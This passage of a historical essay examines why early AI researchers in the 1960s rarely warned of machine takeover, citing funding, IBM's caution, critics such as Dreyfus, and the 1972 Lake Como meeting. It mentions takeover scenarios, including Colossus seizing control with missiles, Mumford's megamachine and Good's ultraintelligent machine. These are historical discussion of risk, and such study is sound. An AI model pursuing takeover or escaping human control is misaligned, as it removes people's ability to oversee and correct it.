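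In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It described three upheavals: weapons that could "obliterate civilization", a worldwide demand for human rights, and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). Most of the memorandum was about cybernation. The committee argued that because Americans received most of their income through jobs, workers replaced by machines could no longer buy what the machines made, and factories would stand idle while people lived in poverty.

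The committee wanted the government to encourage the use of machines and to give every family an adequate income as a right. It worried about losing control of events, and warned that Americans might let "an efficient and dehumanized community" emerge by default. But it meant a badly organised society, not one run by machines with aims of their own. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, who had campaigned against nuclear tests, and Gerard Piel of *Scientific American*, but none of the founders of AI.

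Johnson had proposed a commission on automation two weeks earlier, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1964). Its members included Reuther, the union leader Wiener had written to, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who took no responsibility for any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission concluded in its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), that "technology eliminates jobs, not work."

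The commission's reasoning was largely arithmetic. If output per hour rises by 3 per cent a year, the number of people who want work rises by 1.5 per cent, and average working hours fall by 0.5 per cent, the economy must grow by about 4 per cent a year (3 + 1.5 − 0.5) to keep unemployment steady. If it grows more slowly, unemployment rises, even without any remarkable new invention. From 1953 to 1960, output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year and unemployment rose. After 1960, output grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965.

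The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress attributed the general level of unemployment to weak demand, but accepted that new technology had a large effect on which workers lost their jobs and where. It proposed public jobs and a minimum family income. Five members, including Reuther, agreed with most of the report but regretted that it lacked urgency. Akst thinks the commission was right about the economy as a whole, but adds that automation disproportionately harmed less-skilled workers.

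In an introduction to the report, commission chairman Howard Bowen listed what people feared from technology: nuclear annihilation, pollution, damage to personality, and unemployment. He did not mention machines taking control. His list fits the idea that nearer dangers came first, but Congress had asked the commission to look only ten years ahead and mostly at the economy, so the list was unlikely to include a distant danger.

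### Simon on abundance

Simon's letter of May 1966 came out of this debate. The economist Robert Heilbroner had reviewed Simon's book *The Shape of Automation* and predicted that people would eventually run out of things to buy. Simon expected the average family to have $28,000 a year soon after 2000. Heilbroner replied that this would reach $112,000 by 2045 at 3 per cent growth, and that people could spend so much only if the economy became "a collective vomitorium".

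Simon answered that people with a little warning could find ways to spend $112,000 "without vomiting". More seriously, he argued that economic institutions must determine the level of employment, because unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling after half a century of rapid technological advance. He thought markets could handle most of the adjustment to new machines, and he expected the world's economic problems for the next two generations to come from scarcity, not from having too much.

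He was right that demand would not run out, though Akst notes that he overestimated how fast family incomes would grow. But his argument was about whether people would have work and money. It did not cover who would make the decisions, and machines could control the world even if everyone had a job.

Simon also told Heilbroner that he cared about his own generation and his children's. In 1960 he forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, well within those generations' lifetimes, yet he did not include such machines among his "real problems". The bomb and poverty may have seemed more urgent to him.

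### The critics of technological society

Hong describes a broad pessimism among writers in the 1960s who thought that people had already lost control of technology. Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (French 1954, English 1964) that the pursuit of efficiency was overriding human choice. Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) described technological reasoning as a form of domination. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that people were becoming the servants of the machine they had created to serve them.

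The historian and critic Lewis Mumford came close to warning of a machine takeover. In 1964 he wrote that the great systems of the past, such as the states that built the pyramids, had always depended on people who might disobey. He argued that automation removed this weakness, and that a system that no longer needed human cooperation could escape even its managers' control. He later called such a system a "megamachine", and liked to quote the words "Let man take over!" from the astronaut John Glenn, whose automatic controls had failed in orbit.

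Many readers did encounter the idea that people might permanently lose control. But Mumford's megamachine consisted of bureaucracy as well as equipment, and Ellul was writing about methods of every kind, so neither argument required a computer that could think. Not all the critics opposed the machines. Akst points out that Marcuse welcomed automation because it could free people from work.

Scientists found such broad criticism easy to dismiss. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, when Ellul's ideas came up at a conference, Piel objected that his notion of technique was too broad. The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt joked that Ellul had grown up "mainly on a diet of printed paper". An AI researcher could agree with both men without considering what a very intelligent program might do.

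### Did the nearer fears push takeover out?

Simon gave no evidence that people can worry about only so much, though the idea is plausible. Fears can also strengthen one another. In May 1959 *The New York Times* reported a warning by Wiener under a headline that included the words "Robot 'Brain' Can Destroy Its Creators and Users". Hong cites the article as an example of the fear that a small fault could set off the whole nuclear system. The bomb helped get this warning about machines into the newspaper. It also helped bring warnings about machines into fiction, as in *Colossus*, where a computer takes over the world with nuclear missiles.

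If fears of nuclear war and unemployment had kept machine takeover out of public discussion, takeover should have received more attention when those fears eased. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, and by 1966 unemployment was low. Minsky and Cade both wrote about losing control to machines in 1966, which fits the prediction. But Good had written about extermination in 1959, when both fears were strong, and there are too few texts to show a trend.

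Fears of nuclear war and unemployment explain the public's silence about the dangers of AI better than they explain the researchers' silence. Newspapers have limited space and voters may have limited patience. But specialists can study a danger that nobody else has time for, as physicists had done with the bomb, and people often expect them to.

### Why AI researchers did not copy the atomic scientists

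The physicists and their allies had shown how researchers could warn the public about their own field. In 1955 Russell published a statement on nuclear war signed by eminent scientists. In the Mainau Declaration, 52 Nobel laureates told governments to give up force, even as a last resort, or "cease to exist". Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at Pugwash in Canada in 1957. The founders of AI knew scientists could do this, but they organised nothing similar.

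One reason AI researchers warned less than the atomic scientists did is that the atomic scientists had a real weapon, whose effects Hiroshima had shown. They could ask governments for definite measures, such as an end to testing. AI researchers had programs that proved theorems and played checkers. These had hurt nobody, and no treaty could have dealt with a machine that nobody knew how to build. This would have made a public campaign difficult, but researchers could still have included a paragraph of warning in a paper.

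The atomic scientists' example was also less encouraging at the time than it looks now. Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, complained that none of the scientists who signed Russell's statement had, to his knowledge, studied the military operations likely in a nuclear war. He argued that knowing how to build a bomb did not make someone an expert on its use. Newell had worked at RAND too, and the Logic Theorist ran on its computer. There is no evidence that Wohlstetter's argument influenced AI's founders, but they worked close to people who distrusted this kind of public warning.

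Wiener came closer than any other scientist to applying the physicists' example to computers. In an open letter, Wiener (1947) refused a request for his work on controlled missiles, and two years later he turned down the corporation that wanted his advice on automatic control. But he did not work in AI, and McCarthy had deliberately avoided associating with him. By the 1960s Wiener was also known for a forecast of mass unemployment that had not come true. Anyone who wanted to ignore his warning about machines that pursue the wrong goal could cite that failed forecast, even though the two arguments were separate.

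Computer scientists eventually followed the physicists in warning about nuclear war. In June 1980 a display at the Strategic Air Command showed submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, an error that officials blamed on a 46-cent computer chip, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Alan Borning of the University of Washington worked with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility to study how such failures might start a war, and published the results as *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). By then these researchers had actual incidents to investigate, and the danger they described was that computers would fail, rather than become too intelligent.

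## Money, employers and scientific reputation

The founders of AI worked for a company that sold computers or in laboratories funded largely by the military, and critics were publicly calling the whole field a mistake. Warning people about AI's dangers would have risked the founders' funding and standing, so they had reason to talk about its benefits and leave others to discuss the dangers.

This explanation is attractive because it assumes nothing about what the founders could imagine, but it is easy to overuse. Almost everyone has some interest in what they say, and an interest in sounding calm does not prove that a person was secretly worried. The explanation is stronger if somebody pressured the founders, if the founders said different things in private, or if people with less to lose spoke more freely.

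### IBM and its nervous customers

The most specific story about pressure concerns IBM. In the late 1950s Nathaniel Rochester supervised several AI projects there, including Samuel's checkers program, Alex Bernstein's chess program and Herbert Gelernter's program for proving geometry theorems. *Scientific American* and *The New York Times* wrote about this work. As the story goes, shareholders then asked the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., why he was spending research money on "frivolous matters", and the marketing staff noticed that "electronic brains" frightened customers. An internal report of about 1960 advised against broad support for AI. IBM ended its AI programme and began saying that computers can do only what people tell them.

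The shareholders, the frightened customers and the slogan all come from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, published more than thirty years after the events. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, counts Crevier among the insiders whose early histories tended to celebrate the field's pioneers. Crevier's story of timid businessmen abandoning brilliant researchers fits that pattern, which is a reason to check it.

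There is some further evidence for the internal report. According to "Developments in Artificial Intelligence," a chapter of the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), IBM's interest cooled despite Rochester's early efforts, and the report took a strong position against broad support. The chapter gives no motive. Work on checkers and chess continued, according to the chapter, so IBM did not shut everything down. The book's notes give no source for the report, and the writers relied mostly on published histories and interviews rather than company files.

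Samuel (1983) recalled a simpler objection in the text of a talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*. He said IBM disliked an engineer wasting company time on checkers, so he did much of the work in his own time. He got access to computers by offering his program as a test for new ones, since it could run for as long as the testers liked. When there were several IBM 704s on the test floor, the crews let him use them from 11 at night until 7 in the morning, and he once had four of them learning checkers for most of the night. He did not mention shareholders or frightened customers, but he was mostly remembering the years before 1960, so his account does not refute Crevier. It does show that managers could be unenthusiastic about AI just because it looked like a game.

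Robert Lee's work for IBM shows that the company later took the public's unease seriously. But his 1963 survey came about three years after the internal report, so it cannot show what IBM's managers were thinking when they commissioned or read that report.

IBM probably did cut back, and it may have done so partly to reassure customers. But this explains less than it seems to about why researchers said little about catastrophe. A company whose customers fear thinking machines has a reason to deny that machines think, and Simon was publicly claiming that they do. McCarthy had worked with IBM's researchers after Dartmouth because the company "looked like a good bet" for AI. When it turned out not to be, the field grew instead in universities, where marketing departments had no influence over it. Rochester stayed at IBM and went on to direct research on cryogenics and tunnel diodes. The field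 therefore lost a founder when IBM retreated, but the retreat should have made it easier for the others to discuss danger.

Samuel is the clearest example of a researcher whose views suited his employer, but he presumably believed them. He worked for IBM when he argued in *Science* that a machine can put out only what someone has put into it, a very convenient opinion for the company. He left IBM in the 1960s. In 1983, at the age of 81 and with no customers to reassure, he still described computers as "obedient servants" that would learn if people told them to and told them how.

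### Military money

AI began on a small scale, partly with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Dartmouth workshop, and Bell Laboratories and IBM supported their own staff. The Air Force, through RAND, paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky made a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who ran an electronics laboratory with military funding. Wiesner gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch. In return, they supervised some of the six mathematics students he had promised to support.

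The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing under J. C. R. Licklider. The next year MIT launched Project MAC, a computing project under Robert Fano, with a $2 million grant from ARPA. The National Research Council puts the project's annual budget at $2.3 million and AI's share at roughly a third, which is about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant every year. Newell later said that nothing like it "had been in our wildest imaginings". Sponsored research supplied about 80 per cent of MIT's operating budget in the 1960s, and in 1969 federal agencies provided 96 per cent of the sponsored funds.

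The founders may have made cheerful predictions to get this money. Communications of the ACM credits hype with giving AI its high profile among military sponsors. Technology's Stories dates the field's dependence on ARPA to about the time of Simon's 1957 talk, and notes that the society he addressed had close military ties. But ARPA did not exist until 1958, and its computing office opened in 1962. Simon did have other military sponsors in 1957, so he already had reason to impress such an audience.

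Not all of Simon's forecasts flattered the people in charge. In 1960, as quoted in Communications of the ACM, he expected a future with fewer scientists and executives and more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant). He would have left that out if he had only wanted to please managers and generals.

ARPA asked for little in return for its money. Project MAC's AI researchers had few specific objectives, and according to the National Research Council, McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their laboratories' work as essentially free from immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years. The pressure grew after 1969. A new head of the computing office wanted more reports and more tangible results, and Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military support to research of "direct and apparent" use to the armed forces. The founders therefore had less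 need to please their sponsor in the mid-1960s, when they said little about catastrophe, than a few years later.

But a sponsor can influence people without giving orders. Licklider justified spending on AI by calling it a key to better command-and-control systems, the computers that help officers direct forces. These were close to the machines that worried Wiener most. An AI researcher who took up Wiener's warnings would have been questioning the Pentagon's reason for paying him. Wiener had less to lose because in 1947 he had refused to share his work on missiles.

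This is plausible, but McCarthy's conduct shows how hard it is to separate self-interest from belief. He sometimes said that the Defense Department's money came with no strings attached, but Searson argues that military aims shaped the projects Stanford took on. When students and some faculty members protested against the university's military ties during the Vietnam War, McCarthy defended those ties. His laboratory gained from them, but he was also resisting strong pressure on his own campus. He believed that technology could cure social problems such as poverty and crime, and that faith would have made him an optimist whoever funded his work.

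### Television, magazines and film

MIT's computer scientists did some of their own publicity. In 1961 the university and CBS made *The Thinking Machine*, a programme in the television series *Tomorrow*. Wiesner appeared with the presenter David Wayne and said that computing would "spark a revolution that will change the face of the earth". The programme included a clip from *Metropolis* (1927) in which a robot takes on the appearance of a woman. The robot later incites a riot in the film, so the clip was poorly suited to calming viewers, if that was the aim.

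From 1963 to 1966 MIT also had its own series, *MIT Science Reporter*. In one episode, the computer scientist Fernando Corbató explained time-sharing. At the time, operators usually collected many people's jobs and fed them to the computer in batches, so each person had to wait for an answer. Corbató's system let many people use one computer at once by connecting it to several consoles and giving each a small share of its time. He presented time-sharing, which MIT was building, as necessary if large numbers of people were ever to use computers.

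All this can arguably be seen as a campaign. Government agencies used their money to steer research towards military ends, and MIT's researchers responded by describing attractive futures that required the technology they wanted to develop. Film was especially useful because it can show an imaginary machine working routinely, which leaves viewers thinking that somebody could build it. HAL, on which Minsky advised, made his own approach to AI look achievable. Publicity could also favour one approach over another. In 1968 Minsky described in *The New York Times* a machine that would help construction engineers, and the article stressed that the machine would need to know the properties of objects. This requirement suited symbol-manipulating programs better than networks like Rosenblatt's perceptron, which Minsky and Papert criticised in a book the following year.

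Reading the publicity as a campaign works well for Corbató, who had a definite product to promote, but it explains less well why people did not hear about danger. The September 1966 issue of *Scientific American* is the best test. At least six professors connected with MIT's computing work wrote for it, without a journalist in between, and the notes on contributors mentioned ARPA's funding. If MIT had wanted to keep danger out of its publicity, this was the place to do so, yet Minsky wondered in the same issue whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

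The evidence also consists of researchers' public statements, which cannot show what the researchers gained by making them. Licklider already believed in computing before he joined ARPA, so he did not need a television programme to persuade him. Natale and Ballatore's study of popular magazines similarly shows that researchers spread the idea of the thinking machine, but not why they did so.

### Critics who said AI would fail

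Scientific reputation was a more immediate problem for the founders than money. In the best-known attacks on AI in the 1960s, critics argued that it would not work, rather than that it was dangerous.

Paul Armer, who ran computing at RAND, was defending the field as early as 1960. He stated openly in his paper *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* that he wanted to improve the climate for research on machine intelligence. He argued that intelligence comes in degrees, so a machine could have some of it without having everything a person has. Armer was answering people who thought machines could never be intelligent, so he had to argue that machines could do more than these critics supposed. He had no reason to discuss what might happen if machines did far more.

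In *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), the information scientist Mortimer Taube called the thinking machine a myth. He argued that computers can only follow formal rules, while activities such as translation depend on meaning, which rules do not capture. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more detailed attack in a paper based on a talk he gave at RAND in August 1964.

Dreyfus thought that AI kept repeating a pattern of impressive early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958 and described it as good in the opening, but a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Gelernter, who worked on geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines had not done so by then. Five government agencies spent about $16 million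 on machine translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, with very poor results. These examples were damaging because they suggested that public money was funding unfulfilled promises.

Dreyfus also tried to narrow the discussion. He complained that philosophers and theologians argued about robots that fall in love as though such robots already existed. He thought the only reasonable question for the present was how far a digital computer could reproduce the simple intelligent behaviour of children and some animals. A reader who agreed would regard a warning about superhuman machines as another product of the hype.

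Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of getting almost all his facts wrong and of treating one program's failure as proof that no program could succeed. He pointed out with some pleasure that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while Dreyfus's paper was in press. He also defended Simon's honesty, because he had found that many discussions of AI research were driven by doubts about the researchers' truthfulness.

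Papert's reply to Dreyfus, a draft marked as not for distribution, is the best direct evidence that concern for their field's reputation kept researchers from writing about its social effects. Papert expected "grave social and psychological problems" from robots like Asimov's, sympathised with people who feared for their society and their image of themselves, and wrote that everyone must face the computer's steady encroachment. He said he would have liked to write an essay on how to fit people and machines into one system of thought. But he felt a more direct duty to answer Dreyfus, so he wrote about chess programs and bad logic instead.

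Still, the problems Papert had in mind were social and psychological, and he did not mention machines taking control. Writing one polemic also took only a little of one man's time. Good argued in a single paper that an ultraintelligent machine was feasible and might make the human race redundant. A defender of AI could have done the same, and the warning might even have strengthened his case by showing that he expected such a machine to work.

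### The separation from cybernetics

AI's founders also protected their reputation by distancing themselves from cybernetics. McCarthy's wish to avoid Wiener was personal, but AI and cybernetics also differed scientifically. Searson, drawing on the historians Ronald Kline and Paul Edwards, describes two differences. Cybernetics dealt with continuous quantities such as electric currents, while early AI programs manipulated symbols. Cyberneticists also looked to the physiology of the nervous system and tried to build something like a brain in hardware, while AI researchers looked to psychology and tried to produce something like a mind in software.

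Social warnings fit more easily into cybernetics than into AI, because cyberneticians also studied societies and considered how a new machine might disrupt one to be part of their subject. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson were among the field's leading figures. A student who learned AI as a set of programming methods had less reason to read Wiener on unemployment or war, and might never meet anyone whose job was to think about such things.

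This probably narrowed the field's view, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the founders knew about the warnings. Simon was trained as a social scientist and wrote at length about machines and employment. Samuel had read Wiener, since he published a refutation of him.

Wiener may have had less credibility with AI researchers because he believed too much of what they had claimed. In 1959 he told a philosophy meeting in New York that chess machines would answer a master's moves with the correct textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus traces this to the claim, exaggerated at best, that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program was good in the opening. Some of Wiener's evidence about AI therefore came from its publicity, and a researcher who knew how badly the programs played could dismiss his alarm as a misunderstanding.

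### What researchers said at Lake Como

In June 1972 a group of AI researchers met for five days to discuss the social consequences of their work. The meeting came slightly after the period of the founders' silence, but it is the closest thing to a record of what such people said when asked directly. Powell has reconstructed the meeting from archives.

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, proposed the meeting and spent almost two years arranging it. The Rockefeller Foundation hosted it at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. The ten participants included McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, Daniel Bobrow of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, and Peter Will of IBM. Only Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came from outside computing. The villa's director thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political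 scientists and philosophers.

Michie chose the reading, which included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine and a recent essay in which Weizenbaum criticised the idea that computer scientists could be trusted to protect the public from computers. It left out Wiener's article in *Science* and Mumford's books. Michie also handed out a questionnaire, with one copy for the first day and another for the last. Its questions were how soon machines would match adult human intelligence, whether human culture would wither or flourish as a result, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

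The group had no trouble thinking of dangers. Green's outline of the discussion includes these:

- People might lose their freedom by passing decisions to machines.
- They might lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems.
- Automatic networks that ran cities might disregard human values.
- Computers might help "political megalomaniacs", or help a democracy to watch, persuade and coerce its citizens.
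- Countries might compete ruthlessly in machine intelligence.

They also discussed remedies. Governments could monitor who used large databases, and researchers could write programs that analyse other programs, so that people would not lose track of what their systems were doing. But nobody proposed limiting the research. They all signed a statement accepting that computing had increasingly important social consequences and saying that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, but it did not commit anyone to do anything.

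McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls this kind of claim disingenuous, and she has a point, since the group had just spent days speculating about dates and dangers. But McCarthy had a reason for waiting. In a speech he prepared for the meeting, he argued that AI would itself help people understand the consequences of different policies much better. This supports waiting only if the machines become useful advisers before they become dangerous, and he seems to have assumed they would.

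Powell also thinks that threats to funding made the participants cautious, and her best evidence concerns Michie. In April 1971 he planned a meeting entirely about threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to how people saw their own intellect. He wanted to call it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time it took place, the title referred to "social implications", and the group was also listing benefits, such as computer aids for artists and a great contribution to science. In the meantime, the mathematician James Lighthill had been reviewing British AI research for the government's research council. Michie knew that Lighthill wanted to move money away from building robots, Michie's speciality.

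Fear for their grants was probably not the main thing holding these men back, although the timing fits. Michie had more to lose than anyone else at the villa, yet he kept raising the subject afterwards. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, tried to hold another conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and proposed a course for undergraduates at Edinburgh. Balfour told him that the others showed little support for continuing. McCarthy thought it was too early, even though his laboratory depended on American money that Lighthill did not control.

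There is little evidence of what the founders thought when no grant depended on it. J. C. Shaw, who wrote the Logic Theorist with Newell and Simon, gave Pamela McCorduck an interview for her history of the field. *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (Mirowski, 2003) quotes him as saying that he saw AI "not as the threat continually written about in science fiction" but as a way past the limits of operations research. Shaw was speaking in retrospect and only for himself, but he knew the frightening stories and did not connect them with his work. That sounds more like a sincere lack of fear than hidden alarm.

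### Companies that warn

Leading AI companies now say much more about danger than the leaders of American academic AI did in 1963, when their whole field cost a few million dollars a year at most. Far more money is involved today, so if money kept the early researchers quiet, it ought to keep these companies quieter still. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model to improve security and alignment.

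Warnings may also be good for business. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may interest investors and customers. Warnings could also lead governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, suggests in passing that business motives may be one reason people talk so much about general AI, but he does not test this. He also objects that treating AI systems as independent agents draws attention away from the organisations that build and use them.

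A delay is harder to dismiss than a statement, because the company gives something up while its competitors carry on. But six weeks is not very long, and a company may gain more from a reputation for care than it loses by waiting. Amodei's decision is good evidence that a company with a great deal to lose can talk about catastrophe and act on it, but weaker evidence of the company's motives.

The reply preserves the explanation from incentives, but if money can produce both silence in 1960 and warnings in 2026, money alone explains neither. We also need to know whom the speakers had to please and what those people wanted to hear. Part of the answer is clear for the 1960s. IBM's customers disliked the idea of a thinking machine, ARPA wanted better command systems, and critics were ready to attack any extravagant claim. A researcher who warned that a successor to the checkers program might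 one day end human control would have invited ridicule from people like Dreyfus. Developers in 2026 can point to systems that already do much of what the founders promised, so their warnings are easier to believe.

Ridicule did not stop Simon and Minsky from predicting that machines would match the human mind. Since critics already found that claim absurd, adding that such machines might be dangerous would have done little further damage to the two men's reputations.
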